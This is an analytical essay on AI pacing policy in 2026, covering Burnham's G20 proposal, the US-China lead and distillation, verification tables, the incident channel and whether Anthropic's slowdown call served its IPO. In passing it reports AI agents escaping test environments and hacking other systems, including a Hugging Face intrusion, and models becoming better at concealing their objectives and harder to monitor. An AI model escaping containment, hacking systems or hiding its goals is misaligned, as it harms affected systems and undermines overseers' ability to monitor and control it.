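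Burnham had come close to accepting Amodei's account of the danger. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and said that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction". Press Association's Lynch and Corbett (2026), in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, instead describe the tipping point as the moment when AI would do more harm than good without new guardrails. On either description, his warning was very different from Kendall's speech in June.

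But following his principle would not necessarily slow AI development. It would clearly forbid what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, which companies can't do yet. Its requirements are much less clear for a lab where AI writes most of the code and people choose the experiments, which is roughly how labs work now. Such a lab could double its speed and still say that people were in control.

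Suppose an AI proposes a hundred changes to the next model each day, and an employee has one minute to approve or reject each. She still decides on every change, but she can't understand most of what she approves. If "control" requires her to understand the changes, the lab must slow down until she has enough time or better tools, but if it requires only her signature, the lab can continue as before. A G20 agreement would have to define "control" to have much effect on the pace of AI, and governments that want a deal quickly will be tempted to leave the definition vague.

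The timing is also awkward, because G20 leaders usually meet late in the year and the period in Amodei's forecast begins in March. The Next Web reported in September that the US had been asking the G20 not to create any mechanisms for governing AI, so Burnham would first have to persuade the US, where most frontier labs are based, to change its position.

Britain could act sooner at home by reviving the bill it shelved in 2025. In early December it still had no law written for frontier models. In less than six months, the government had gone from promising to win at AI to warning that people might lose control of it. That change could make a British law easier to pass in 2027, but it had not yet led to any new legal duties for the companies.

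## China and the prospects for international agreement

The G20 agreement Burnham wants would achieve little without China. Amodei's plan also depends on China. In September he wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", which has by far the most advanced AI of any autocratic country, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The third step of his plan is to seek that cooperation on safety. In the same essay he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

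### How much room the lead gives

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Amodei accepts this, and says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He argues, as quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

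On this reasoning, export controls make a slowdown feasible, because the longer China takes to catch up, the more time American companies can spend on safety. Anthropic credits the controls with protecting a substantial American lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

The lead in models is short, though. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer gap for hacking. Both gaps are shorter than the one or two years Amodei hopes to gain.

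Slowing down more gently doesn't let American developers gain more time than their lead. Suppose the lead is three months, Chinese developers keep their present speed, and American developers drop to half of theirs. After six months the Americans have made three months' worth of progress and the Chinese six, so they are level. The Americans have gained three months, because the same work would have taken them three months at full speed. If they slow by only a quarter, the lead lasts a year, but they still gain only three months. To gain more before the lead is gone, they need Chinese developers to slow down too. The table assumes the same three-month lead and American developers at half speed.

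| Speed of Chinese developers | How long the lead lasts | Time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of present speed | 6 months | 3 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 62.5% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 50% | Indefinitely | No fixed limit |

Even the low end of what Amodei hopes for requires China's AI development to slow by more than a third, whether through export controls, an agreement or something else.

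Both estimates of the lead are rough because they compare open-weight models with closed ones, and companies in both countries have unreleased models. Epoch AI's figure also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. More fundamentally, Bauschard asks what the US is supposed to be leading in, since one country can be ahead in benchmarks and the other in robotics or manufacturing. Drones, for example, need factories and minerals as well as software. If he is right, China would not gain military dominance if the US fell a month behind on a benchmark, and Amodei's limit is stricter than it needs to be.

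### Would China slow down if America did?

A slowdown by the leading developer might also slow its followers, because of distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch, but it stops helping once the copy is about as good as the original. A developer that depended on distillation would therefore move at roughly the leader's speed, as in the bottom row of the table.

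There is good reason to think Chinese companies distill American models. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing so on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Anthropic had already said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

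Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) cites a US official who said that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, a defense that does not deny that Chinese developers used it on US models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

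Everyone quoted here has a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, sells models that others copy and wants tighter controls. I would give more weight to "one factor among several," but only because it is such a weak claim. It places Chinese developers somewhere in the middle of the rankings.

A company can also withhold its new models, which limits distillation without slowing its research. Anthropic is doing this for now while it improves its tools for detecting misuse. The approach works well only if other leading companies withhold their models too, since a Chinese developer can learn from any strong model on sale.

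### How China answered

Beijing replied to Amodei's essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan remarks that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

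The state-run Global Times also quoted three researchers, who are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

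The weak point of an equal slowdown, as Xiang points out, is that the US would keep its lead and export controls would go on widening it. China would give up its chance to catch up and get only safety in return. That safety is worth something to China, because a botnet that took over the internet would take over Chinese computers too, but Chinese leaders may doubt that the danger is as great as Amodei thinks. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, adds that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might act against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before they gained it.

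The two aims could be combined. The US and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while the US and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But those rivals had roughly comparable arsenals, so neither was agreeing to stay behind. The obvious way to make a deal attractive to China would be to relax some chip controls in return for restraint that inspectors could verify. Amodei rules this out, at least for now, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backed three bills on chip controls in November (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security).

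Chinese officials take some of the risks seriously. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot then published the model's weights, although its score was still far above the previous model's 33%.

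### The incident channel

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version calls it AI throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

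The announcement didn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Nothing in the announcement limits how fast either country develops AI.

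The channel would have done little in July, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July and Washington couldn't have reported it before then. Officials might also have decided that the attack didn't qualify, since the US had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. But if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, a quick call could have stopped Beijing from mistaking a runaway test for an attack by the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

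Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be more useful for pacing, because countries can't agree on a capability threshold without tests they both trust.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it, which Bessent described to CNBC (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement restricts how armies use AI but not the speed of development. Three days before the meeting, the US had further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The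 US was thus discussing safety while restricting chips, much as Amodei recommends, and China continued to take part in the talks.

Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump opposed global AI rules at the same gathering. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The American government may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a binding agreement than the Chinese one for now, though Xi can easily favour coordination in general terms while Trump is refusing it.

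### What each country could verify

Amodei would back a pause only if it were verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He doubts that such a pause would last, and prefers measures such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026). How much a freeze or slowdown could rely on verification depends on what it restricts.

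| | What a rival could learn from outside | What inspectors could add | What would stay hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many the few advanced factories make | Counts at declared sites | Smuggled or stockpiled chips |
| Data centres | Large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Electricity records and lists of users | Small sites and machines rented abroad |
| Training runs | Very little | Records of jobs and total computing power | Runs split into pieces, or false records |
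| Capabilities and safeguards | The behaviour of released models | Tests of unreleased models | Better algorithms and undeclared models |

Large training sites are much easier to detect than small ones. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts and is hard to hide from satellites. A site with 10,000 chips needs only 15 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre, but it could still complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a country could do important work at sites that nobody noticed.

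A cap on the largest data centres would therefore be the easiest limit to verify, and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would be close to the hardest. An inspector checking the waiting period would have to know which model each researcher was using on a given day, and would also see many commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about its research before publication, and would presumably be even less willing to show it to a Chinese official.

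Jordan Ryan thinks countries should start on this problem early. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), which discusses Amodei's June proposals, he argues that a closed group of democracies can't verify risks that lie outside it. He prefers the example of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which has inspectors and which rivals joined as well as friends. But he acknowledges that in 2001 the US rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons after a decade of work on it. Verification for software is more like verification for biology than for uranium, because small teams can do dangerous work with equipment that also has innocent uses. Large training runs are the partial exception, because they need thousands of specialised chips.

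### The UN, Paris and Brussels

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The framework could include China from the start, as Ryan wants, but its supporters would have to overcome Trump's opposition. The period in Amodei's forecast also begins eight months before Guterres's deadline.

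The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, places few obligations on its signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

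The European Commission has more power than either. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that most prominently called for a slowdown, as early as December because their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would exclude the July tests. The law also covers Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so the Commission can impose safety requirements on both American and Chinese companies without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree, though only on those that want European customers.

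## Whether the call served the companies that made it

When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so many people suspected the essay was good for business. Amodei expected this, and wrote that Anthropic's work on AI risk and regulation had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

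Critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its lead, managing investors before the share sale, and calling for restraint it doesn't practise. The evidence is much stronger for some of these accusations than for others.

### Rules as a moat

Three days after the essay, the blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". A company can beat its rivals by improving its own product or by making theirs more expensive to produce. Economists call the second strategy raising rivals' costs. Regulation can have this effect even when every company faces the same rule, because much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the company's size.

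Any fixed cost hurts small companies more than large ones. Anthropic, for example, expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its evaluation work with Accenture, or about $200 million a year. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the evaluation work costs Anthropic about 0.3% of its revenue, while the same spending would take 20% from a company with revenue of $1 billion a year. No proposed law would require every developer to spend that much.

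How many small companies the rules would burden depends on whom they cover. Amodei wants his November principles to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but a law needs a numerical threshold. Anthropic favours 10²⁵ training operations for large developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, such a run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. So a threshold based on compute alone would cover companies that don't threaten the leaders yet but might one day. California's SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic apparently wants some test of size too, and whether its proposal burdens newcomers will depend largely on the details of that test.

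People with different interests have made the accusation, some of them well before the essay. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture and was damaging start-ups. He is a venture capitalist, so he makes money when start-ups do well. A month later Yann LeCun, a leading advocate of open models, said people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released the weights of its models for years.

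Commentators on the right and left, who don't compete with the labs, were also suspicious in September. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) rejects the idea that antitrust law has to give way "so you can form a cartel". In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, written for the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

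These critics have a stronger case about audits than about slowing development. A capability threshold lets rivals catch up while the leader waits, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would prefer a rule that slowed everyone by the same proportion.

Anthropic would gain from a threshold if it got its safeguards approved before its rivals did. That is plausible because its rivals would have to change more of their practices. Karpf points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted.

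A joint slowdown could also save the leading companies money, since they wouldn't have to replace their models so often. Anthropic's savings would be limited, because it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and presumably has to pay for most of it however fast it trains models. It needs its revenue to keep growing to meet those commitments.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in October fits poorly with the theory that the company wanted rules to keep out smaller rivals. A company with that aim would ask for demanding, expensive audits, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves and compete on price. It looks more like an attempt to keep the rules light for everyone. Light rules would also serve Anthropic's interests, but they wouldn't keep newcomers out.

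### The share sale

Anthropic began the process of selling shares before it said anything publicly this year about slowing down. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company confidentially filed a draft prospectus on 1 June, and that its research institute argued three days later for preserving the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

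| Date in 2026 | The share sale | The call to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files a confidential draft | |
| 4 June | | Its institute argues for keeping the option to slow or pause |
| 12 September | | Amodei publishes his first essay |
| 26 October | The prospectus becomes public | |
| 19 November | Trading begins | |
| 30 November | | Amodei publishes his second essay |

Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the theory that the warnings were advertising. According to this theory, a product that might take over the internet must be very powerful, and Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. If the theory were right, we would expect the company to emphasise the danger to investors. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down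 how much the company would pay for safety.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says in the filing that its models do a growing share of its safety research and have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. So Anthropic told investors much the same about the danger as Amodei had told the public, but less prominently.

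These warnings are weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe, because the company had legal reasons to include them. US securities rules require a company selling shares to describe the main factors that make the shares risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement leaves out a material fact it should have contained. The law's special protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public share sale, so detailed warnings are even more useful to a company making one.

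It is also common for companies to disclose a sprawling set of risks, says Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The State of AI, a website, had expected Anthropic's lawyers to describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. They partly did, but leaving extinction out would clearly have helped disappointed shareholders sue, because Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

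Another theory is that the essay was meant to limit the damage from Coxon's resignation four days earlier. That would explain the timing well, but so would the events of the summer. Even if the essay was a response to the resignation, Amodei may already have believed what he wrote.

### What the share price shows

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO. They opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

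The 17% rise benefited the people who had bought at $83, rather than rewarding Anthropic for the essay. They gained about $14 billion on an offering of that size. Anthropic would have collected more of that money if it had charged a higher price.

Nobody can trace the rise to the essay either. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in September, so we can't compare the price just before the essay with the price just after. Over the next ten weeks, investors learned a great deal about the company's revenue, its spending and its dispute with the Pentagon. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% on the day of the rise, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US indexes were at seven-month lows. Even if the essay had clearly raised the price, that wouldn't show that Amodei intended it to.

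The company's statements to investors about slowing down are better evidence. Before the IPO, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could delay products. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, 11 days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed its next pretraining run.

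A cynic could say that Anthropic waited until it had the investors' money. People who bought shares after the share sale but before the call might reasonably ask when the company decided on the delay. But a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to tell new shareholders that its next product would be late. Founders and employees usually have to wait some months before selling most of their shares, so they would normally still suffer if the price fell.

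Karpf thinks the share sale shows Amodei's priorities. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but writes, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Postponing the sale wouldn't have slowed Anthropic much at first, because the company already had about $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures. But another $81.3 billion can buy a lot of computing power, and Anthropic is raising it during what Amodei calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Karpf's point is fair, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had been short of money.

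The sale also gives Anthropic less of an excuse to hurry than most companies would have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests this might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to speed up. If it does speed up, the decision will probably have been its founders', and most of their wealth is presumably in its shares.

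### The promise Anthropic dropped

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. By the spring when it filed to go public, it was worth more than 200 times as much.

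Seven months after dropping the promise to pause alone, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The two decisions are consistent, because if a lone pause only changes who leads, as Anthropic argues, it makes sense to seek a joint slowdown instead. But this view is also convenient for a leading company, which never has to make a large sacrifice until its rivals agree to do the same.

In November, Amodei brought back something like the old promise when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is weaker than the 2023 version, which would have required the company to pause when its safeguards fell behind, even if its leaders still believed AI could be built safely.

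On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed it. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

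The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly. They may agree that Anthropic is inconsistent, but many would presumably disagree about whether it should slow down or stop warning people. The organisers also timed their criticism to get attention from the share sale, so if we distrust Anthropic's essay because it came shortly before the sale, we should consider its critics' timing too.

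The prospectus supports their main accusation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". He could reasonably reply that he only wants to forbid full recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic is still telling investors that it has to get as close to that as the law and its own ethics allow.

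### The race to the top

In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and he doesn't think better intentions would fix this. He argues that Anthropic is a big business and will behave like one, so the rules it asks for will suit it. He wants governments to hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and to enforce this so strictly that companies slow down to avoid fines that would put them out of business.

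Safety and profit sometimes align, so "cannot" goes too far. A catastrophe would ruin Anthropic along with everyone else, and customers pay for reliable models. Karpf needs only the weaker claim that safety and profit will sometimes conflict, and that nobody should rely on the company to choose correctly when they do. Liability works poorly for disasters too big for any company or insurer to pay for, which is a good reason to also have safety rules, as Amodei proposes.

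Amodei answers the general charge by arguing that the race to the top, in which rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices, puts self-interest to good use. He says that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

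Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates will say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. A bigger problem is that the method should work best for practices that are easy to copy. Within hours, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, the one step that didn't slow anyone down. A recruit's preference is unlikely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

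Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. In its dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the court case ends. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for a principle, though this one concerns how people use AI and not how fast it improves.

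Delaying the next model is more relevant. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, and the six-week delay set all of the growth back by six weeks, later revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.6 billion lower for a quarter the size of the last one. The real cost is probably far smaller, because much of the growth comes from existing models and Anthropic's research continues during the delay. But even a tenth of that estimate would be $260 million a quarter, which is a lot to pay for publicity.

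Mowshowitz concludes overall that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that somewhat hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. That seems right, and it is roughly what we should expect from sincere people running a company with strong incentives to do otherwise.

### What a bad motive would change

Even if Amodei stood to gain from the call, his motives can't change what METR found in the records of the July agents, or the UK AI Security Institute's finding that newer models are harder to monitor. His argument depends on evidence like this, so it makes sense to examine the evidence before his motives.

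Motive matters more where we have to take Anthropic's word. The September essay's publication tells us little about how dangerous AI is, because Anthropic might have published it out of either worry or self-interest. The claim that AI progressed drastically faster this summer rests largely on the labs' own accounts, so it deserves somewhat less trust. That applies to OpenAI's accounts as well, since it was also preparing a share sale.

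A company's motives matter most when someone has to write the rules and check compliance. An interested company can give lawmakers accurate information and still choose a threshold that suits it, pick an evaluator it likes and redact whatever would embarrass it. Governments should therefore listen to Anthropic about what its models can do, but they shouldn't let it decide how strict the limits are or who enforces them. This would be true even if Amodei were entirely sincere, because a later chief executive might not share his intentions.

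### Conduct that would settle it

The most informative behaviour is what a sincere company would do and a cynical one wouldn't.

| Situation | Would suggest sincerity | Would suggest self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a better model | Anthropic keeps waiting until its safeguards are ready | It shortens the wait |
| A model nears a limit | It applies criteria that it published beforehand | It rewrites the criteria |
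| Evaluators embarrass the company | It fixes the problem and keeps them | It ends or narrows their access |
| Congress writes a bill | It asks for the same rules in private as in public | It lobbies quietly for weaker ones |
| Rules would burden small developers | It supports exemptions or pays into a common fund | It insists on equal costs for all |
| A proposed limit would erase its lead | It supports the limit | It finds a reason to prefer another |

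Anthropic's record is mixed. It delayed a training run without being legally required to, and it let METR stay on site after METR publicly questioned Anthropic's risk assessment. But it also rewrote its pause policy as its models became more capable, and its private October bill was weaker than the law Amodei publicly asked for six weeks later.

OpenAI can cite the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it was sincere. It gave up a product, although it released a successor within two months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to keep waiting while a rival pulled clearly ahead, which would be the hardest test of their sincerity.
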